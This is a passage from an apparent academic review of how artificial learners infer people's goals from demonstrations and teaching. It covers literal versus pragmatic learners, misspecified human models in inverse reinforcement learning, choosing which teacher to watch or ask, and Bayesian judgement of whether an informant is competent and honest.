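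The theorem doesn't quite support Milli and Dragan's suggestion that a literal robot may be safer to build. The two mismatches involve different teachers, and the literal learner leads partly because it has the better one. A designer can't choose who will teach her robot, so she should compare the two columns within each row. In the table, the pragmatic learner gains 0.031 with a pedagogical teacher and loses 0.063 with a literal one, so it's worth building only if more than two thirds of people teach pedagogically. But if the penalty for a question is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the gain is 0.063 and the loss 0.025, and the pragmatic learner does better once 29% of people teach pedagogically. The theorem doesn't show which of these situations a designer is in.

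### Sixty people and eight possible rewards

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the routes that 60 people had walked in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile game while either just playing or showing a partner which colours were safe. Each learner guessed the reward function it rated most probable out of eight, and its score was how often it guessed right. The models of people used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match the routes best.

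As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, which the theorem rules out if its assumptions hold. This difference wasn't significant, so the test doesn't show that expecting teachers to teach does harm when they are teaching. Still, the pragmatic learner had no detectable advantage with people who were teaching, even though it was built for them.

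When simulated teachers replaced the people and followed the pedagogical model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one. The trouble with human teachers must therefore come from some difference between real people and the model of them. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' ball-drawing task, where the teachers were also artificial, the pedagogical teacher and the learner designed for it reached every goal twice as fast as the literal teacher and learner.

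People given the same task vary in how they behave. Of those who were only playing, 89.7% behaved more like the literal model than the pedagogical one, but only 70.0% of those asked to teach behaved more like the pedagogical model. The other 30% may have ignored the request or tried to teach in a way the model doesn't capture.

Milli and Dragan used simulations to test how much this matters. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogical model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%. They also simulated teachers who chose each move from the pedagogical model with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise from the literal one. The value of $\alpha$ that best fitted the whole group of real people was 0.5, and with it the pragmatic learner was right 97% of the time. But individuals differed a lot, and many had an $\alpha$ near 0 or 1. When each simulated teacher was given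 the $\alpha$ of a real person, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90% again. The literal learner's accuracy hardly changed in any of these simulations.

So variation between people lowers the pragmatic learner's performance by about ten percentage points. That doesn't fully explain why its lead over the literal learner disappeared with real people, because in the simulations it was still ahead at 90%. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and those departures hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

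### Better predictions and worse inferences

One way to correct the learner's model of the teacher is to estimate how pedagogical people are. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic learner the step-by-step mixture as its model of the teacher, but it inferred the rewards no better than before, even though the mixture fits human teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model does. Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fits far better, perhaps because each pure model gives almost no probability to a few of the moves that people make. The result they plot uses the same $\alpha$ for everybody, so it is weaker evidence about a learner that estimates $\alpha$ for each person, as the differences between individuals seem to require.

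A model can predict people better and still be no more useful for working out what they want. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a set of nine observations. There are two goals, A and B, and three possible actions, which we can call left, middle and right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, times observed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Goal B, times observed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
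| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A model's predictive likelihood is the probability it assigns to all the observed actions, given the goals. This is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$ for the first model and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$ for the second, so the observed actions are four times as probable under the first.

The inferential likelihood reverses the question. It is the probability that a learner gives to all the true goals when it knows only the actions and uses the model in Bayes' rule, here with equal priors. Left always means A and right always means B, whichever model the learner uses. Only the three middle actions are in doubt. Under the first model, the middle is equally likely for both goals, so the learner gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time:

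$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^3 = \tfrac18 = 0.125.$$

Under the second, the middle points to B with probability 2/3. The learner is wrong-footed by the one case where the goal was A and helped in the two where it was B:

$$\tfrac13\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{27} \approx 0.148.$$

The worse predictor is the better guide to people's goals. (The paper prints the exponent in the last formula as 3. That appears to be a slip, since the data contain only two such cases, and it would give 8/81, or 0.099, which would put the second model behind the first and undo the argument.)

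The first model scores lower, even though it matches the observed frequencies exactly, because the learner's prior is wrong. The learner assumes that A and B are equally common, but B occurs six times out of nine. The second model overstates how often B leads to the middle, which happens to offset the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the better predictor would again score higher, with 4/27 (about 0.148) for the first model and 16/125 (0.128) for the second.

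So the example needs a second mistake for the first to cancel. But a learner that models people always makes several mistakes, so removing one may not improve its inferences. A model also scores better for predicting things unrelated to the goal, such as how often people hesitate, while inference depends only on how the probability of an action differs between goals. One could instead fit a model directly for inferential likelihood, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because the formula's denominator sums over every possible goal.

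### Does a fixed menu make teachers easier to model?

A learner that expects teaching can still succeed with real people. Yuan and colleagues' teacher-aware learner beat a naive one when students taught by picking the most helpful of ten arrows. A simple explanation is that the learner knew what the students were choosing from. A learner that watches a teacher take a freely chosen route has to guess what else the teacher considered, and can easily guess wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) treats being wrong about a person's options as a separate problem.

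Pu and colleagues' pattern game fits this explanation, since the pragmatic robot could list every symbol that people might have placed instead. But Vaduguru and colleagues' experiment with text patterns doesn't fit, because people could make up any string they liked, rather than choosing from a menu of ten, and the network trained to expect helpful examples still did much better than the original.

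Feedback may be the better explanation. Yuan and colleagues' students saw a map of what the learner currently believed. The robot in the pattern game guessed again after every square, and people teaching text patterns could keep adding examples, up to ten, while the network was still wrong. In all three cases, teachers had a chance to correct a learner that misread them. The players in the coloured-tile game had no such chance, because they finished their routes before any learner saw them.

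No experiment separates the two explanations, and the studies also differ in their learners, tasks and instructions. A clean test would either give players of the tile game a menu of ten ready-made routes without feedback, or let them walk freely and show them what the learner concluded. The menu may plausibly help, but the evidence so far doesn't show that a learner needs one.

### How wrong can a model of a person be?

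The choice between literal and pragmatic is one case of a wider problem. Every learner that infers goals has some model of people, and all such models are wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. They imagine a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward under which its model would reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. An error is harmless in the stricter sense if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and in the weaker sense if it makes the same policies optimal.

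If a learner assumes that people act optimally, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer a reward that fails in both senses. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann policy still gets the ranking right if its only mistake is the value of $\beta$, because assuming $\beta = 1$ when the truth is 2 just makes the inferred rewards twice as large. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling for a closely related model, and adds a bound for experts who are slightly mistaken about their own objective. The reward inferred from such an expert transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's mistaken objective does, apart from the usual estimation error.

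No other mistake in the Boltzmann policy is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. The weaker guarantee, that the same policies stay optimal, covers many more mistakes. It holds as long as the real person takes every action some of the time and takes the best actions most often.

A pedagogical teacher can violate even that condition. Suppose the grass and the pavement are equally good routes, and she takes the grass three quarters of the time to show that walking on it is allowed. A literal learner with $\beta = 1$ that can consider any reward will conclude that walking on grass is worth about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more to her than walking on the pavement. It may then cross lawns even where the pavement is quicker. Milli and Dragan's literal learners couldn't make this mistake because they considered only "fine" and "off limits" in the grass example, and no colour could earn points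 in the tile game. So the literal learner's robustness in their test may depend a good deal on a short, well-chosen list of hypotheses.

Skalse and Abate also show that nearly all natural models lose both guarantees if the learner is wrong about how actions change the world or about how heavily the person discounts the future. But these results are about getting the optimal policies exactly right, and they expect that a nearly correct model would usually lead to nearly correct policies. They study the size of such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

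Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, directly measure how closely the learner's model matches the person's behaviour. They show that for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, like a driver who is quite likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees and hardly ever by 12.30.

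The good news is a bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate of them, and $D$ the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts, over the situations she gets into. ($D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

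The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many kinds of behaviour satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't. They also assume that the behaviour would identify a single reward if the model were right, which sets aside the general ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

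They tested the relationship on simulated people who were impatient, overestimated their control, or were still learning the task. In some grid worlds, for example, a person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth more. An impatient person stops at the waypoint, and a learner that models her as patient underestimates how much she values the goal. In every case, small errors in the learner's model of the person were accompanied by small errors in the reward it inferred.

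The last test used ten real people, who had to land a spacecraft on a pad whose position the learner didn't know. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually changed the learner's model of the pilot from a near-perfect one to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the better the learner located the pad.

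Hong and colleagues conclude that refining a model of people will steadily improve the inferred rewards, which seems to contradict the nine observations above. But their theorem only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error can rise while the bound falls. The bound also falls slowly. It applies to the squared distance, so the model's divergence must drop to a quarter to halve the distance allowed. In the test with ten people, each change moved the model directly towards the truth. Researchers who don't know the truth can't arrange that, and they may well replace one wrong model with another that is wrong in a different place. The test also pooled everyone's flights into a single policy, so it couldn't show the effect of individual differences, which caused part of the trouble in the tile game.

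A teacher's behaviour can also change while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes, including that of Evans and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues, assumes a fixed policy. The paper studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. Teachers have a further reason to change, because they find out what their learners have understood.

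### Learners that correct their teachers

If teachers are so hard to model, perhaps the learner should help people teach. Milli and Dragan suggest this, and wonder whether simpler robots might do better because people find them easier to teach. A more ambitious approach is a second-order learner, which models what the teacher believes about it and tells her when she seems to be wrong.

In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) proposed a robot learner that would estimate how sensibly its teacher interprets what it says. They worried that teachers in a card-sorting game might decide the robot is irrational, stop listening to it and work through the cards in a fixed order. The robot would start its statements with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if" so that the teacher could tell how much it had understood. The paper describes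 planned experiments and has no results.

In 2026, Callaghan and colleagues reported results from a study with 30 people. By then the learner was looking for two habits in its teachers. Someone teaching that red cards go in one bin and blue cards in the other tends to keep placing red and blue cards, because the rule is about those colours, and to forget the cards that would rule out sorting by shape. She also tends to expect the learner to talk about colour, and may misread it when it talks about something else. The learner kept several models of the teacher, with and without these habits, and gave more weight to those that predicted her moves. If she seemed to misjudge what it knew, it told her which rule it thought she was trying to teach and which other rule was still possible.

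People placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the two comparison learners described earlier, one that borrowed its timing for double statements and one that made them at random. This was true after single statements, which were of the same kind for all three learners (p < 0.001 against random timing, p < 0.025 against borrowed timing), and after double statements (p < 0.003 for each comparison). So it helped both to know when to say more and to say something about the teacher's beliefs.

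Participants rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that it had understood them, and many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. Participants seem to have taught better without noticing. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the game being simple enough that most people found a good enough strategy whatever the learner said.

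The study is good evidence that a learner can improve its teacher. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the learner's model of the teacher is wrong, because the learner chose among models its designers had written. In a simulation where one of those models was correct, the learner became 99% sure of it. Real teachers surely have habits that none of the models covered, and the study didn't measure how the learner interpreted them.

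### Teachers that model their learners

An artificial teacher can instead model the learner. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) simulated a teacher that first watches a learner in a small room with four coloured doors and their keys. The learner wants to open one of the doors and may see only a few squares ahead. The teacher uses Bayes' rule to infer which door the learner wants to open and how far it can see, then chooses a demonstration to help the same learner in a building nine times as large. Demonstrations that show where more things are take longer, and the teacher's score is the learner's reward minus a penalty for the demonstration's length.

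Two of the teachers inferred the learner's goal and how much it could see. One had an exact model of how each kind of learner behaves. The other used an approximation, a version of the Boltzmann policy with almost no noise. The other two teachers did not use their observations. One always gave the demonstration with the best average score across all kinds of learner, and the other always showed every key and door. The table gives all four teachers' average scores with learners that could see only a 3-by-3 area and with learners that could see everything.

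| Teacher | 3-by-3 view, after a full episode | 3-by-3 view, after ten actions | Full view, after a full episode | Full view, after ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the learner exactly | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Models it approximately | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best demonstration on average | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Shows everything | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After a full episode, modelling the learner helped a lot if the learner was short-sighted. A teacher with an approximate model of the learner scored nearly twice as high as the better of the two fixed demonstrations, and one with an exact model came within 0.01 of a teacher that knew everything about the learner from the start. Modelling mattered less for learners that could see everything, because they needed little help.

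Grislain and colleagues found that after only ten actions, the approximate model was worse than useless for short-sighted learners because it misinterpreted their behaviour. The model assumes that a learner which doesn't yet know where its key is wanders at random, but the real learners searched methodically. Early moves are presumably mostly searching, and a model that allows for so little noise will treat them as strong evidence. The pragmatic learner makes the same mistake when it sees someone take the pavement, except that here the teacher is misjudging the learner.

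In these simulations, the teacher had a complete list of possible goals and fields of view, so the results don't show how well such a teacher would do with people. They do suggest that a teacher with an approximate model should wait before relying on it. After observing ten actions, that teacher would have done better to give every learner the demonstration that was best on average.

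## Deciding whether to watch someone, and whom

The learners described so far were always given a demonstration, a set of examples or a teacher ready to answer their questions. Often, though, a learner must first decide whether to look for help at all. Watching others takes time it could spend trying things out, and most of the people it could watch are busy with their own affairs.

A learner can follow a fixed rule such as copying whoever is most successful, keep a record of each source, or infer what a source wants and knows. Inference takes the most computation, so it is only worth using if it does something a rule or a record can't.

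### Copying the successful when success is hidden

Copying others indiscriminately is a poor rule because, as more members of a group imitate instead of exploring, the person being copied is more likely to be relying on wrong or outdated information. Copying only successful people avoids this, but the learner has to know who they are. Most experiments on this rule show everyone's scores. *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when the scores are private.

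The players moved around a screen looking for an invisible, slowly drifting circle, and earned points while inside it. They couldn't see when others were earning points, but they could see others stop or slow down, which players tended to do when they found the circle.

Bayes' rule turns a stop into evidence. Suppose that a player is inside the circle 17% of the time, stops 85% of the time when inside it and stops 5% of the time when outside it. The probability that a stopped player is earning points is then

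$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.17}{0.85 \times 0.17 + 0.05 \times 0.83} \approx 0.78.$$

If players outside the circle stopped 20% of the time, the same stop would give a probability of only 47%.

Hawkins and colleagues simulated groups whose members made this kind of inference, and compared them with groups whose members moved towards the middle of the crowd or copied somebody at random. The inferring groups spent more than 20% of their time in the circle with only three members, while the others stayed below 20% even with six. In an experiment with 682 people, those who played alone spent 17% of their time in the circle and those in groups of six spent 23%. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the inference model can explain a gain of this size.

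However, the inference in this game amounts to the rule "go where somebody has stopped", which neither rival model had. The simulations therefore show that being selective helps, but not that it requires inference. Hawkins and colleagues argue that nobody would arrive with such a rule, because success looks different in every environment. In another of their experiments, players couldn't stop, so those who found a good place turned in tight circles instead, and larger groups still scored higher. A learner could perhaps pick up the new cue by noticing what it does when it's doing well, but that is already a simple way of modelling other people.

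People were selective about when to copy, too. Hawkins and colleagues put 28 participants among four simulated players and controlled who was earning points. Participants moved towards players that had stopped, but only when they weren't earning anything themselves. Copying seemed to help less when the scores were noisy. Players then settled for worse places, so settling was weaker evidence of a good one, as in the 47% case above. (The statistical evidence for this was modest, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against reading too much into it.)

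### Keeping a record of each teacher

A learner that can measure its own progress can check whether copying people helps, so it doesn't have to know whether they are successful. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, built a learner that does this for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to learn to throw a ball to different distances and heights, and to place it at different angles. Placing was harder because the arm had to come almost to rest.

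There were three simulated teachers. One could throw, and the other two could place. The robot could mimic a teacher, which means copying the movement, or emulate one, which means trying to get the same result in its own way. It could also practise alone, so it had seven strategies in all. Each round went roughly like this:

1. The robot picks a kind of goal and a strategy together, usually favouring combinations that have recently brought the fastest progress for their cost. (Asking a teacher costs twice as much as practising alone.) In 5% of rounds it picks at random, so that it keeps exploring.
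2. If the strategy involves a teacher, the robot asks for a demonstration.
3. It tries out a number of movements.
4. It measures how much closer it can now get to the goal, and updates its record for that combination.

After 8,000 movements, this learner made smaller errors overall than learners that used only one strategy. It rarely asked the thrower for help with placing, and it increasingly practised alone as it improved. This is a sensible result of rating teachers by progress instead of skill, since a learner who has caught up with an excellent teacher no longer benefits from their help.

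The robot misread part of one placing teacher's movements, taking two of the settings for their opposites. It soon learned not to mimic him, but went on emulating him as often as the other placing teacher, whose results were just as good. Inferring the misread teacher's goals and beliefs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the robot read his movements. A record reveals problems of any kind, including kinds the designer never thought of.

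The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing well, because Nguyen and Oudeyer didn't include a learner that picked among the seven strategies at random. Some of the benefit may come just from mixing strategies.

A record is also little help when circumstances change, as with the friend who had already eaten, and it is slow to catch up. Suppose a learner expects a friend's choice of restaurant to be good 90% of the time and, after each evening, moves this estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest result. If she starts going out only to meet people and no longer cares about the food, three bad dinners in a row lower the estimate to 72%, 58% and then 46%, and only after the third does the learner stop expecting a good one. Some models speed this up by also tracking how changeable each source has been, but they still have to see some bad results first. A learner that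 understands why she is going out can adjust before the first bad dinner, and it can also make a reasonable guess about a stranger.

### The cost of acting and the cost of watching

*Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes an earlier version of this decision, in which a learner compares, for each new case, the expected cost of classifying it alone with the cost of asking a teacher. That learner knows it will get the right answer if it asks, whereas someone who watches a stranger may gain nothing, depending on where the stranger is going.

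Ying and colleagues address this with their Rational Mentalizing model, which they tested in the treasure-hunting game mentioned earlier. A player has to reach a particular chest on a grid. A coloured barrier may block the way, and the player needs an amulet of the same colour to get through it. Several wizards of that colour stand around the map, but only one has the amulet. The player loses 3 points for each step and 5 for each visit to a wizard. Instead of moving, the player can give up 1 point to watch another character take one step. An expert character knows which wizard has the amulet, but the player doesn't know which chest the expert wants.

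At every turn, the model compares two costs. $C_{\text{self}}$ is what it would cost to stop watching and go. The other is the expected cost of watching first:

$$Q_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i p_i\,\big[c_{\text{obs}}\,T_i + C_i\big]$$

Each $i$ is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and $p_i$ is its probability, which comes from the joint inference of goals and beliefs described earlier. The model simulates what the character would do under each hypothesis. $T_i$ is the number of steps the model would have to watch to learn what it could, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the cost of watching one step, and $C_i$ is the cost of finishing the game afterwards. The model watches if $Q_{\text{obs}}$ is lower than $C_{\text{self}}$. After each step it updates the probabilities and compares again, and it stops watching once $Q_{\text{obs}}$ is no longer lower. If there are several characters,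 it computes $Q_{\text{obs}}$ for each and watches the one with the lowest value.

Suppose one blue wizard is two squares above the player and another is two squares to the right. The chest is three squares up and three to the right, behind a blue barrier. Visiting both wizards and then going to the chest takes 10 steps and two visits, which costs 40. A player who knew where the amulet was would need only 6 steps and one visit, which costs 23.

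An expert is standing nearby. If she also needs a blue amulet, three steps will show which wizard she is heading for, so watching will cost 3 + 23 = 26 in all. If she wants a chest that isn't blocked, the player will spend six steps finding that out and still have to visit both wizards, for a total of 46. Let $p$ be the probability that she needs the amulet. Watching pays if

$$26p + 46(1-p) < 40,$$

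which is true when $p$ is above 0.3. At $p = 0.5$, for example, the expected cost of watching is 36, so the player should watch.

After one step, the player can ignore the point already used. The two totals fall to 25 and 45, while the total for acting stays at 40, so the player should keep watching if $p$ is above 0.25. The player therefore needs slightly less confidence to continue watching than to start, as long as the expert's first step didn't count against the hypothesis.

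The threshold depends heavily on how the model estimates costs. Its formula for $C_{\text{self}}$ adds up the cost of visiting every wizard still in question, as if the amulet were always with the last one. In the example, the player has an even chance of finding it at the first, so the average cost of acting is 31.5. If the player used averages throughout, watching would be better only when $p$ was above 0.52. The model may also overestimate the cost of watching, which would lower the threshold, because it counts all six steps in the bad case, while a player who reconsiders after each step might give up after one or two.

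### Four experiments with people

Ying and colleagues recruited 321 people for four experiments and analysed data from 298, excluding the rest for unusually low scores. They compared how many steps people and models spent watching on each map. The table gives the correlations for the full model and for the best of three reduced models. For the last two experiments, it gives a separate correlation for each character that people could watch.

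| Experiment | Characters to watch | Chests | People analysed | Full model | Best reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One expert | 1 | 53 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 2 | One expert | 3 | 94 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Two experts | 3 | 78 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.61, 0.36 |
| 4 | One expert, one novice | 3 | 73 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.33 |

A model that always watched exactly twice as long as people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The measure of agreement mentioned earlier penalises such differences. The full model scored 0.89 on it, and none of the reduced models scored above 0.21.

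Each reduced model lacks part of the full one:

- The "Mentalizing Observer" infers goals and beliefs but doesn't compare costs. It watches for as long as it might learn something, even if a wizard is standing right next to it.
- The "Rational Observer" compares costs but doesn't infer goals. It assumes that it will know where the amulet is once the other character has visited a wizard.
- The "Naive Observer" does neither. It watches the experts until they visit a wizard.

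The Rational Observer was the best of the three in every row of the table, but it also differs from the full model in a way unrelated to inferring minds. It decides once, at the start, whether to watch for a fixed time or not at all. A version that could reconsider after each step might have matched people better.

The experiments also leave out the most interesting rival models. Ying and colleagues argue that reliability tracking can't explain their results, but they didn't run a model that tracks reliability. Such a model would have had little data to use, because each round was independent and players couldn't build up a history with any character. In everyday life people usually have such a history, but the paper's model can't use it. The model also doesn't cover characters that teach on purpose or have a reason to mislead.

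People watched more than the model did, most noticeably when the model watched only one character and people occasionally glanced at the other too. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may be curious, or may be hedging in case they have misread the characters. If they are hedging, an artificial learner with an imperfect model of others might benefit from hedging too.

### Why it can pay to watch the novice

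In the fourth experiment, one of the two characters was a novice who didn't know where the amulet was. If a blue barrier blocked her way, she went to the nearest blue wizard, then to the next nearest, until she had the amulet. Ying and colleagues told players which character was the expert and which was the novice. On some maps, people preferred to watch the novice, and the full model also favored watching her, although a rule such as "learn from experts" would never pick her.

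In a game with two blue wizards, the novice may be standing beside one of them. When she visits him, the player isn't shown whether he gave her anything, but can tell from where she goes next. If she heads for the barrier, he had the amulet, and if she heads for the other wizard, that wizard has it. The player therefore knows where the amulet is after watching her for two or three steps. The expert may be on the far side of the map, where it takes eight steps to see which wizard she is heading for.

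With six wizards, the novice is less useful, because five times out of six her visit rules out only one of them. The expert still walks straight to the right one, and people watched the expert on maps like this. The value of watching a character depends on how much the player will learn from the character's next few steps, and expertise is only one factor in that.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found something similar for learners that ask questions. Their teachers say which of two restaurants they prefer, following a Boltzmann policy. If the learner already knows that restaurant A is better than B but not by how much, asking a teacher who never makes mistakes is pointless, because she always picks A. A noisier teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73% of the time if the difference in value is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. The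 more often she picks B, the closer in value the two restaurants must be.

Barnett and colleagues simulated a learner that could choose among 21 teachers with $\beta$ between 0 and 4. For each question, it calculated which teacher's answer would improve its estimates the most. Over 100 questions, it learned the true values more accurately than a learner that always asked the most rational teacher. It usually started with the more rational teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved on to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

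This only works if mistakes are more common when the options are close. A distracted person may be just as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one, so her mistakes wouldn't show how large the difference is. The learner also has to know each teacher's $\beta$, which Barnett and colleagues gave it in advance.

### Does choosing sources well improve results?

The 2026 experiments can't show whether the Rational Mentalizing model would help an artificial learner, because all four models predicted people's total costs well, and the layout of a map probably determines most of the total. The 2025 study is more helpful. Ying and colleagues had each model play the game itself, on 54 levels with one expert to watch.

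| Infers goals and beliefs | Compares costs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 76.7 |
| Yes | No | 78.9 |
| No | Yes | 83.7 |
| No | No | 86.0 |

People averaged 77.4. Inferring goals and beliefs saved about 7 points whether or not the model compared costs, and comparing costs saved about 2. Most of the saving came from judging when to stop watching. On one map, the expert's turn after three steps revealed which wizard she wanted. With two more wizards on the same map, her goal became clear only after seven steps, and both people and the inferring models watched until then. On another map, she turned out to be heading for a chest that didn't help the player, and the inferring models left after three steps while the other models kept watching.

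This is an encouraging sign that inference improves performance, but the standard errors are large and the models without inference are crude. The full model is also not penalized for the computation it uses. In the 2026 version, Ying and colleagues listed every combination of goal and belief and computed the probabilities before the game began, which wouldn't be possible in a world with many people and many possible goals.

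In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) built an artificial learner that decides when to ask a teacher and which one to ask, and measured how much reward it earned. The learner recommends AI conferences to a student. On each of 1,000 days, it either recommends a conference or asks a professor which of two types of paper is more relevant. A recommendation earns a reward that the learner can't see and that depends on how relevant the paper is. The only drawback of asking is that the student gets no paper that day. One professor answers at random, one almost at random ($\beta = 0.01$) and one almost perfectly ($\beta = 50$). The learner plans several days ahead, weighing how much an answer might help later against the lost recommendation.

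Over 20 versions of the task, this learner earned more than learners that explored for the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then settled on one conference. But those learners were at a serious disadvantage because they based their estimates of relevance on the professor with $\beta = 0.01$, who would pick a type worth 8 over a type worth 1 only 52% of the time. Even so, the two that explored longest went on to recommend the best conference about as often as the active learner did, and they earned less because they had spent so long exploring.

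A fairer comparison kept the same planner but had a randomly drawn professor answer each question. This version earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference, so choosing the teacher clearly mattered. That result was almost inevitable, because one professor was good and the other two were nearly useless.

The learner models how accurate its teachers are and what they cost, but not what they want. It assumes they all have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they report them. This is closer to tracking reliability than to the Rational Mentalizing model, although the learner works out the value of an answer before asking.

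Freedman and colleagues also applied it to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy. It was the only method that both reduced infections and found the most effective vaccine. Yet a learner that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more of the reward that the active learner was trying to maximise, probably because it saved the cost of the tests. However, a trial that never finds out which vaccine works best is of little use to later patients.

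## Judging whether a teacher is knowledgeable and well meaning

In the conference example, the learner assumed that all three professors wanted the same thing and differed only in accuracy. Real advisers have their own interests. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) mentions a woman whom you can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much then, but she has a reason not to share what she knows.

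They write that a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent. She is competent if she has true information on the topic, and benevolent if she intends to share it with this audience. She may lack benevolence because she is malicious or because she is indifferent, as when someone gives a stranger directions without caring whether the directions are right. Both conditions depend on the topic, the listener and the circumstances.

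Sperber and colleagues use "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that protect people against accidental or deliberate misinformation from others. A vigilant learning agent would adjust how much it learns from a source according to the source's competence and motives. They stress that vigilance is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. Their analogy is a crowded street, where people walk without fear of collision partly because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else.

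A single reliability score combines how knowledgeable a teacher is with how well meaning she is. Vervet monkeys stop acting on the alarm calls of an individual that has given several false alarms, and according to Sperber and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that they come to treat its calls as noise. That works well enough for alarm calls. But suppose two people have each given you good advice half the time. One was guessing, while the other always knew the answer but lied whenever she wanted the prize for herself. Both score 50%, but the second is an excellent source whenever you can tell what she wants.

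### Two boxes and three kinds of informant

Someone has hidden a sweet in one of two boxes, and an informant points to one of them. The learner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she knows where the sweet is and wants to help, a 0.3 chance that she is guessing, and a 0.1 chance that she knows and wants to deceive. A helpful informant who knows is always right, a guesser is right half the time, and a deceiver is always wrong. The first tip is therefore right with probability

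$$0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

The learner then opens the boxes to check the tip. If the tip was right, Bayes' rule eliminates the deceiver and leaves weights of 0.6 for the helper and 0.15 for the guesser. If it was wrong, the helper is eliminated, leaving 0.15 for the guesser and 0.1 for the deceiver. The table shows these weights divided by their total and continues for another round.

| Tips checked so far | Knows and helps | Guesses | Knows and deceives | Chance that the next tip is right |
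|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| One right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One wrong | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| One right, one wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

After one wrong tip, the learner should reject the next tip and open the other box, which will be the right one 70% of the time. A learner that keeps only a score, starting at 0.75 and moving a fifth of the way towards each new result, will have a score of 0.60 after one wrong tip. It will therefore follow the next tip, which will usually be wrong.

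A score that moved faster would fix this particular case, but it still couldn't use other evidence about the informant. If the learner saw her look into both boxes before she pointed, she can't have been guessing, and the learner can conclude from one wrong tip that she is a deceiver. The learner can conclude nothing about her motives from the same tip if she had no chance to look. A robot that can work out what its teacher sees, as Leonardo did with the hidden buttons, already has part of what it needs to tell these cases apart.

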